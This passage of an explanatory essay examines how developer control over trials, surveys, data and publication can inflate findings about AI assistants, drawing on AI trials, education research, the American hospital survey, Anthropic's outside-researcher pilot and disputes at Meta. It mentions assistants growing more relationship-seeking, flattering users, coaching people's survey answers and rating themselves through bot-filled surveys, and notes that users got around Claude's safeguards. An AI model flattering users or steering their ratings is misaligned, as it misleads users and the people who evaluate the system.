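Developers can run randomised trials too. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Google DeepMind, asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a model on five consecutive days. The model had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile drawn from a questionnaire for another, and neither for a third.

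Over the five days, people's sense of closeness to the AI and their view of its competence and usefulness changed mainly because they kept talking to it, rather than because it knew about them. Without the third group, Google could easily have credited these changes to personalisation, which AI companies are keen to sell. The researchers also registered their plan in advance.

The trial still has some of the faults of a survey of retained users. It excluded anyone who missed a day's session, and the paper's 4,960 conversations amount to five for each of the 992 people. If people who disliked the conversations were more likely to miss a day, the results describe only those willing to continue.

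### Developer and independent studies in education

Nobody has compared enough trials of AI assistants to say how much a developer's involvement changes the results, but researchers have made that comparison in education. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) used the What Works Clearinghouse, an American government archive of research on school programmes. For the same programme, studies conducted or funded by the developer reported effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did.

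The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes a 2019 draft of the work, which covered 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones. The draft also counted a study as a developer study if one of the developer's employees took part, a rule that would include the MIT and OpenAI trial.

Better programmes might attract more developer studies, which could explain the difference, but not a gap between studies of the same programme. The draft found 18 programmes with studies of both kinds. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely to withhold disappointing results. An independent researcher usually has a government or foundation expecting a report, while a company can call a failed trial a pilot and leave it unpublished.

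Selective publication could produce a gap of this size even if every study were conducted honestly. Suppose a programme truly raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and each study's estimate has a standard error of the same size. If developers publish only the half of their studies with the highest estimates, the published average will be about 0.36, or 1.8 times the true effect.

Another explanation is which pupils are counted. After random assignment, one developer study dropped some pupils from the group that received the programme. If that group loses its weakest pupils while the comparison group keeps its own, the programme will appear to work even if it does nothing.

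Developers also often write their own tests. A HuffPost blog post reports Marta Pellegrini's analysis of reading and mathematics studies in the same archive. Programmes had an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations on tests made by researchers or developers, and 0.19 on independent tests. The larger effect would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 70th, and the smaller one to about the 58th. *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) examined 645 studies and found effects about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests.

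A developer can reply that its own test covers what the programme teaches, while a general test covers much that the programme doesn't. This defence is reasonable only if the test is also fair to the comparison group, which it isn't if it includes material that only one group has studied. An AI company does something similar when it asks only whether its assistant saves time, which is what it designed the assistant to do.

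Developers may also give teachers more help during their own studies, so that the programme works better there than in an ordinary school. The larger figure would then be accurate for the study but too high for a school that buys the programme. Wolf and colleagues consider the cause of the gap unsettled. The ratio of 1.7 is good evidence that who runs a study can matter, but dividing an AI company's figures by 1.7 would not reliably correct them.

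### The limits of trials

Most of the AI trials involved far less use than a regular user would have.

| Trial | Who ran it | People | Time per person | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | METR | 16 | About 31 hours of work, AI allowed on some tasks | After the last task |
| Fang and colleagues | MIT Media Lab and OpenAI | 981 | About 2.5 hours of conversation | Four weeks |
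| Kirk and colleagues | Mainly Oxford and the AI Security Institute | 2,028 | About 2 to 3.5 hours | Four weeks |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Mainly the AI Security Institute | 2,302 | 20 minutes | Two to three weeks later |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Google DeepMind | 992 | 75 to 100 minutes | Fifth day |

Someone who talks to an assistant for half an hour a day exceeds the highest of the four conversation totals within a week. These trials can detect effects that appear quickly, but they provide little evidence about years of use. A finding of no effect on well-being is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is harmless to someone who has confided in it every evening for months.

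Paying participants helps keep them in a trial. About 95 per cent of the people in Luettgau and colleagues' trial came back for the follow-up, and 89 per cent completed the four weeks of Kirk and colleagues' trial, so neither lost many of the people who would have left an ordinary product. But some of them probably talked to a chatbot they disliked because they were paid to. In ordinary life they would have deleted it, which would have ended any harm it was doing.

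Assigned use can also hide a benefit. Suppose a conversation about a personal problem improves well-being by 0.3 standard deviations for the one person in five who has a pressing problem, and does nothing for anyone else. A trial that assigns everybody to have the conversation will find an average gain of 0.06. If only people with pressing problems choose to have it outside the trial, the average gain among users is 0.3, five times as large. Assigned use can hide harm in the same way if the people most likely to be hurt are the most likely to seek out an assistant.

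METR reduced this problem by letting programmers decide whether to use AI on each task where it was allowed, so it measured the effect of having AI available, which is closer to ordinary use. Luettgau and colleagues let people choose health, careers or relationships as a topic, but those people still had to discuss a personal problem.

Trials also take time to run and publish, while the models keep changing. Luettgau and colleagues published in November 2025 but tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. A newer model might give better advice, but it might also be more inclined to befriend people. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking each year. An old trial can therefore make a current assistant look either worse or better than it is.

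Researchers also protect their participants in ways a product may not. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, a filter checked GPT-4o's messages and replaced any it flagged as harmful before participants saw them. Leaving the filter out would have been wrong, but its use means the trial can't show how such messages affect people.

A trial can easily miss serious harm to a few people. If warm AI had lowered emotional health by one standard deviation for 2 per cent of users, the average would have fallen by 0.02 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues' margin of error on emotional health was 0.05 either way, so they could not have detected a fall that small. In 0.018 per cent of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, the user regretted an action and blamed Claude for it. At that rate, Akbulut and colleagues' 4,960 conversations would contain about one such case. Developers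 can search millions of conversations for these cases, but outside researchers can study those conversations only if a developer lets them.

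## Who runs the survey, sees the data and may publish

Access to conversations is one of at least five powers that determine how independent a study is, and each gives its holder a way to raise the score. For example, a developer can hire an outside polling company but still choose which users it surveys, or let the company choose them but withhold a bad result.

| Power | How its holder could raise the score |
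|---|---|
| Choosing the respondents | Survey only people who used the assistant in the past week |
| Writing the questions | Ask "How much has the assistant helped you?" |
| Holding the data | Show outsiders only a favourable summary |
| Changing the product during the study | Release a warmer version just before the survey |
| Publishing | Run several surveys and release the best |

A team can bias its survey results without intending to. For example, one that postpones a survey until it has fixed an annoying bug may only want to avoid wasting users' time.

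Control over publication alone can be enough to bias the result. If an outside firm runs four fair surveys, each with a typical error of 3 points, and the developer publishes only the highest result, the published figure will be about 3 points too high on average. Picking the highest result favors surveys that erred upward, which is also why the best score among ten equally good versions is too high.

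### The American hospital survey

American hospitals use a survey that divides these powers. HCAHPS (the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems) asks patients about their stay after they go home. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, introduced it in 2006 and has published each hospital's results since 2008. The results make up a quarter of the quality score that determines part of a hospital's Medicare payment, according to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024).

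A survey company approved by CMS usually chooses which patients to survey. The hospital gives the company a list of discharged patients, and the company removes ineligible people and draws a random sample. CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026) reports that 18 approved companies handled 99.98 per cent of surveys in the second quarter of 2025. Hospitals that ran their own surveys accounted for the rest.

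Patients who vowed never to return to the hospital are as likely to be sampled as those who loved it, so the survey avoids the main fault of surveying only retained users. But it leaves out patients who died in hospital or went on to a hospice or nursing home, including many of the sickest.

The survey goes out between 48 hours and 42 days after discharge, so a hospital can't pick the moment when a patient is most grateful. Hospitals must also survey patients every month, which makes it pointless to improve the service for a single survey week. All patients get the same 32 questions, in English or an official translation. Hospitals can add up to 12 of their own, but only at the end, where they are less likely to affect the official answers.

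CMS's *HCAHPS DRAFT Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2024), a draft of the rules that took effect in January 2025, also forbids hospitals to offer patients any reward for answering, show them the survey in advance or tell them that staff hope for a 10. Staff can't wear buttons that say "Always", the best answer to many of the questions. Even a poster that says "Our goal is to always address your needs" breaks the rules, but "What can we do to improve your care?" is acceptable.

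An assistant has far more opportunity to coach people than a poster does, because it talks to them every day. A similar rule for assistants would forbid developers from having their assistants mention the survey or repeat the wording of the best answer. The hospital rules also keep survey respondents' identities from the staff who treat them. For an assistant, that would mean keeping a user's survey answers out of its memory.

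CMS adjusts the scores for the kinds of patients each hospital treats. If 80 per cent of older patients and 70 per cent of younger ones would give any hospital the top rating, a hospital where 80 per cent of patients are older would score 78, and an equally good one where 20 per cent are older would score 72. Recalculating both scores for an even mix of ages gives 75 for each. Without such an adjustment, a comparison of two assistants might mainly reflect who uses them. Like weighting, the adjustment misses unrecorded traits, so a hospital could still gain by attracting patients who are easier to please.

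CMS also adjusts for whether patients answered by post, by phone or online. *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients* describes a randomised experiment comparing these methods among 36,001 patients at 46 hospitals.

CMS, not the hospital, publishes the scores, response rate and number of completed surveys for every participating hospital with at least 25 completed surveys in a year. A hospital therefore can't hide a bad result by calling the survey a pilot.

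### Whether the hospital survey resists gaming

Medicare began tying payments to the survey in October 2012. If this had led to widespread gaming, scores should have risen faster afterwards, particularly at the hospitals whose payments depended on them. *Patient hospital experience improved modestly*, a study of the years 2008 to 2014, found neither pattern. Most of the improvement came before the payments began, and hospitals outside the payment programme improved too. Researchers supported by the Commonwealth Fund, a health care foundation, found that overall ratings at 3,452 hospitals rose by 6.1 percentage points over the same six years.

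This evidence is encouraging but indirect. From 2008, when CMS began publishing the scores, hospitals had a reason to game the survey, so gaming could explain some of the earlier rise. The payments may also have been too small to change what hospitals did, for better or worse.

By contrast, officials have been concerned about gaming in figures that hospitals report about themselves. *CMS Validated Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Data*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), mentions a joint warning from CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about hospital staff manipulating infection data.

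A project at a Florida hospital shows how staff could raise patient survey scores. In *Impact of Early Admission Surveys on Physicians' Communication Skills*, Bryant, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) asked 41 patients the survey's three questions about doctors a day or two after admission. If a patient didn't answer "Always" to all three, the researchers told that patient's doctors, who had been trained to communicate better and then made a special effort to do so. The share of patients who answered "Always" to all three rose from 44 per cent to 83 per cent on the day of discharge.

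Some of this may be real improvement, since patients benefit when doctors explain things more clearly. But the questions cover the whole stay, so a patient who truthfully answers on the second day that doctors "usually" listen can't truthfully answer "always" on the sixth. At least 16 patients changed their answers in this way, probably because they were judging the doctors by their latest visits or had guessed which answer the staff wanted. The project had no control group and used its own survey, so its effect on the official scores is unknown. The draft guidelines for 2025 forbid asking patients questions like those in the official survey before they receive it.

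The survey companies aren't fully independent either, because hospitals hire them. PRC, one of the approved companies, advertises the high response rates of its phone surveys. It points out that hospitals with higher response rates tend to have higher scores, and that this could help their ratings and payments. Getting more patients to answer is legitimate, but a company whose customers want high scores has a reason to look for every permitted way to raise them.

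CMS trains and inspects these companies, and can ask to be included in their mailings to check what patients receive. But its *Addendum to the HCAHPS Quality Assurance Guidelines V19.0* (2026) prohibits the companies from distributing the reports on CMS's site visits, so outsiders can't use those reports to judge how often anyone breaks the rules.

A developer could copy much of this system by giving an outside firm a list of everyone who had used its assistant, including people who left. It would be harder to copy CMS's power to make hospitals take part by cutting their payments. An independent firm would still record opinions that the assistant had influenced; the man who quarrelled with his brother, for example, would give the same answer whoever sent him the survey.

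### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of how people use Claude. They were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, which ran the trials of programmers described in the previous section. Anthropic believes these are the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data (Anthropic, 2026).

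Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, but none of the researchers could read them. The researchers wrote questions such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?", and Claude answered these for every conversation. A tool called Anthropic Insights then grouped the answers into categories, and the researchers received only a description of each category and the number of conversations in it.

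By contract, Anthropic could review the work only for users' privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, its own confidential information and the accuracy of the research. The researchers may publish results that are inconvenient for the company. Anthropic has also released the outputs the groups received, so others can check the conclusions against them.

According to the appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic also chose the three groups, partly because it already had relationships with them. It drew the samples, ran the tool and paid for the runs. Its staff reviewed every category before the researchers saw it and had the final say on what to share. They altered or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the categories in each study, mostly to avoid revealing how people had got around Claude's safeguards.

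They also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions, because they strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading categories. They may well have been right, but Oxford couldn't check by reading the conversations. The choice of partners also matters, even when the contract protects them, because a group that hopes to be invited again has a reason to be tactful.

None of the early results Anthropic describes is particularly unwelcome to the company, so they are a weak test of the freedom to publish. Stanford found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half of the conversations, more than earlier research had suggested. Oxford and METR were still writing up their work when Anthropic announced the results.

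Anthropic warns that the tool is sensitive to how researchers word their questions. If a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. In Anthropic's invented example, researchers ask about people's attitudes to running, and Claude might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Claude also tends to exaggerate problems, and can describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy".

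Anthropic's researchers revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups had to test theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. But people in WildChat use chatbots more casually, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

These errors matter if researchers use the tool to measure what users think. An earlier check found that about 3 per cent of conversations did not clearly fit their category, but it covered only their topics. Anthropic says the check did not validate the tool's judgements of users' emotions.

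In Oxford's early results, users seemed more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. But Claude judged both its own warmth and the user's mood, so a single mistake could affect both ratings. Suppose warmth and mood are unrelated across 100 conversations, with 25 in each combination of warm or cold and happy or unhappy. In 20 of them, five from each combination, a cheerful tone leads Claude to record a warm assistant and a happy user, whatever the truth.

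| Claude's record | Happy user | Unhappy user | Share happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm assistant | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Cold assistant | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The 17-point difference comes entirely from Claude's mistakes. Oxford's result may still be correct, but the researchers would need another measure of mood, such as users' own answers, to confirm it.

METR compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI with the times programmers had recorded in an earlier study, and found that the two were correlated. This is useful, but correlated estimates can still be too high. If every estimate were double the true time, the correlation would be perfect and the time saved by AI would look much too large.

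Even
 with perfect judgements, the tool doesn't collect answers from users, so researchers who want to know whether people endorse Claude's effect on them would also have to run a survey.

### Two disputes at Meta

METR's sample included conversations from before and after the release of a new Claude model so that the researchers could compare them. Changing the product during a study is a bigger problem when it affects a comparison that was supposed to stay fixed. Such a change caused a dispute over research on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, which academics carried out with staff at Meta, which owns both.

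Meta paid for the research and its staff handled the raw data, but it agreed in advance not to block papers because of their findings. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, considered the research trustworthy. But in a 2023 article in *Science*, he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and argued that it should not be a model for future work, since Meta had decided how independent the research would be.

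In one of the experiments, some users saw posts in chronological order while others kept the usual algorithmic feed. After three months, the two groups' political attitudes hardly differed. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the project's results added to evidence that the main features of Meta's platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, during the experiment. The "usual" feed therefore differed from the one people normally had. Meta had announced some of these measures publicly. Random assignment still made the comparison fair for those three months, but the results may not apply to the feed Meta used before or afterwards. A developer could cause the same problem by making its assistant less flattering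 while outsiders compare it with a rival.

The other dispute is about publication. Court filings from American school districts suing Meta, made public in November 2025, describe a 2020 internal study called Project Mercury. Meta worked with the research company Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using its products. According to the filings, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and Meta then ended the work without publishing it.

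Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company stopped the study because its methods were flawed. According to the filings, which are one side's account in a lawsuit, Meta staff blamed the results on negative media coverage of the company. This objection is reasonable in principle, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it and answer accordingly. But the filings also say that other employees privately defended the findings, and the independent experiment by Allcott and colleagues had found that leaving Facebook improved well-being. If Meta had published the study with its objections, other researchers could have judged whether the flaws were serious.

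### What the American rule on reviews covers

American law restricts some kinds of selective publication. In August 2024, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, which took effect that October. It bans fake reviews, including AI-written reviews attributed to people who don't exist. Companies may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, present a review site they control as independent, or use threats to suppress bad reviews. They also may not hide reviews on their own site for being negative while implying the site shows all or most of those submitted. The Commission can seek fines from companies that knowingly break the rule.

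A developer that filled an app store with invented praise for its assistant would therefore break the rule. But the rule defines a consumer review as one that appears on a site or platform for displaying reviews, so it doesn't cover a thumbs-up that only the developer sees. It also doesn't require developers to survey users who left or to publish every survey. A developer that ran four surveys and advertised the best result would instead be subject to the general American ban on deceptive advertising, which is harder to apply when the published percentage is accurate.

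### AI-written answers in outside surveys

Outsiders can survey a developer's users without depending on the developer, usually through online panels of people paid small sums to answer questions. But AI could easily corrupt such surveys, as the political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*. He built a program that answered questionnaires in the character of an invented person. It passed 99.8 per cent of the standard checks for inattentive or automated respondents and cost about five cents per survey.

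Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 false answers would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 election. So few were enough because the races were close. An approval figure is harder to move. If 600 of 1,000 real respondents endorse an assistant, adding 50 false endorsements raises the figure from 60 to 62 per cent, and adding 250 raises it to 68.

Most people who use AI to fill in surveys probably just want the payment. Their answers could still bias the results, because a model may output an opinion that seems typical of users. If someone has ChatGPT fill in a survey about ChatGPT, the assistant is in effect rating itself.

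Recruiting panel members by post from random addresses makes it harder to sign up invented people, although a real member can still hand the questions to an AI. The hospital survey has the further advantage of sampling from a list of actual patients. Only the developer has a similar list of accounts. It could give the list to an outside firm, which would draw the sample, send each person a single-use link, and keep the answers, so the developer would not decide who gets the survey.

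### Legal access to data

Developers can refuse such an arrangement, but Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers approved by a national regulator a right to internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, even without the company's consent. The detailed rules came into force on 29 October 2025. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include serious harm to people's mental well-being.

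The right covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service as a very large platform or search engine, which requires an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, but researchers gain access only if the Commission also designates it. An assistant that answers without searching the web fits the definition of a search engine less well, so designating ChatGPT's search feature might still leave out many personal conversations.

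Where the right does apply, it covers data that a company already has. Researchers could use it to request ratings or usage records, but not to require a developer to set up a holdout group, survey former users or keep its assistant unchanged during a study.
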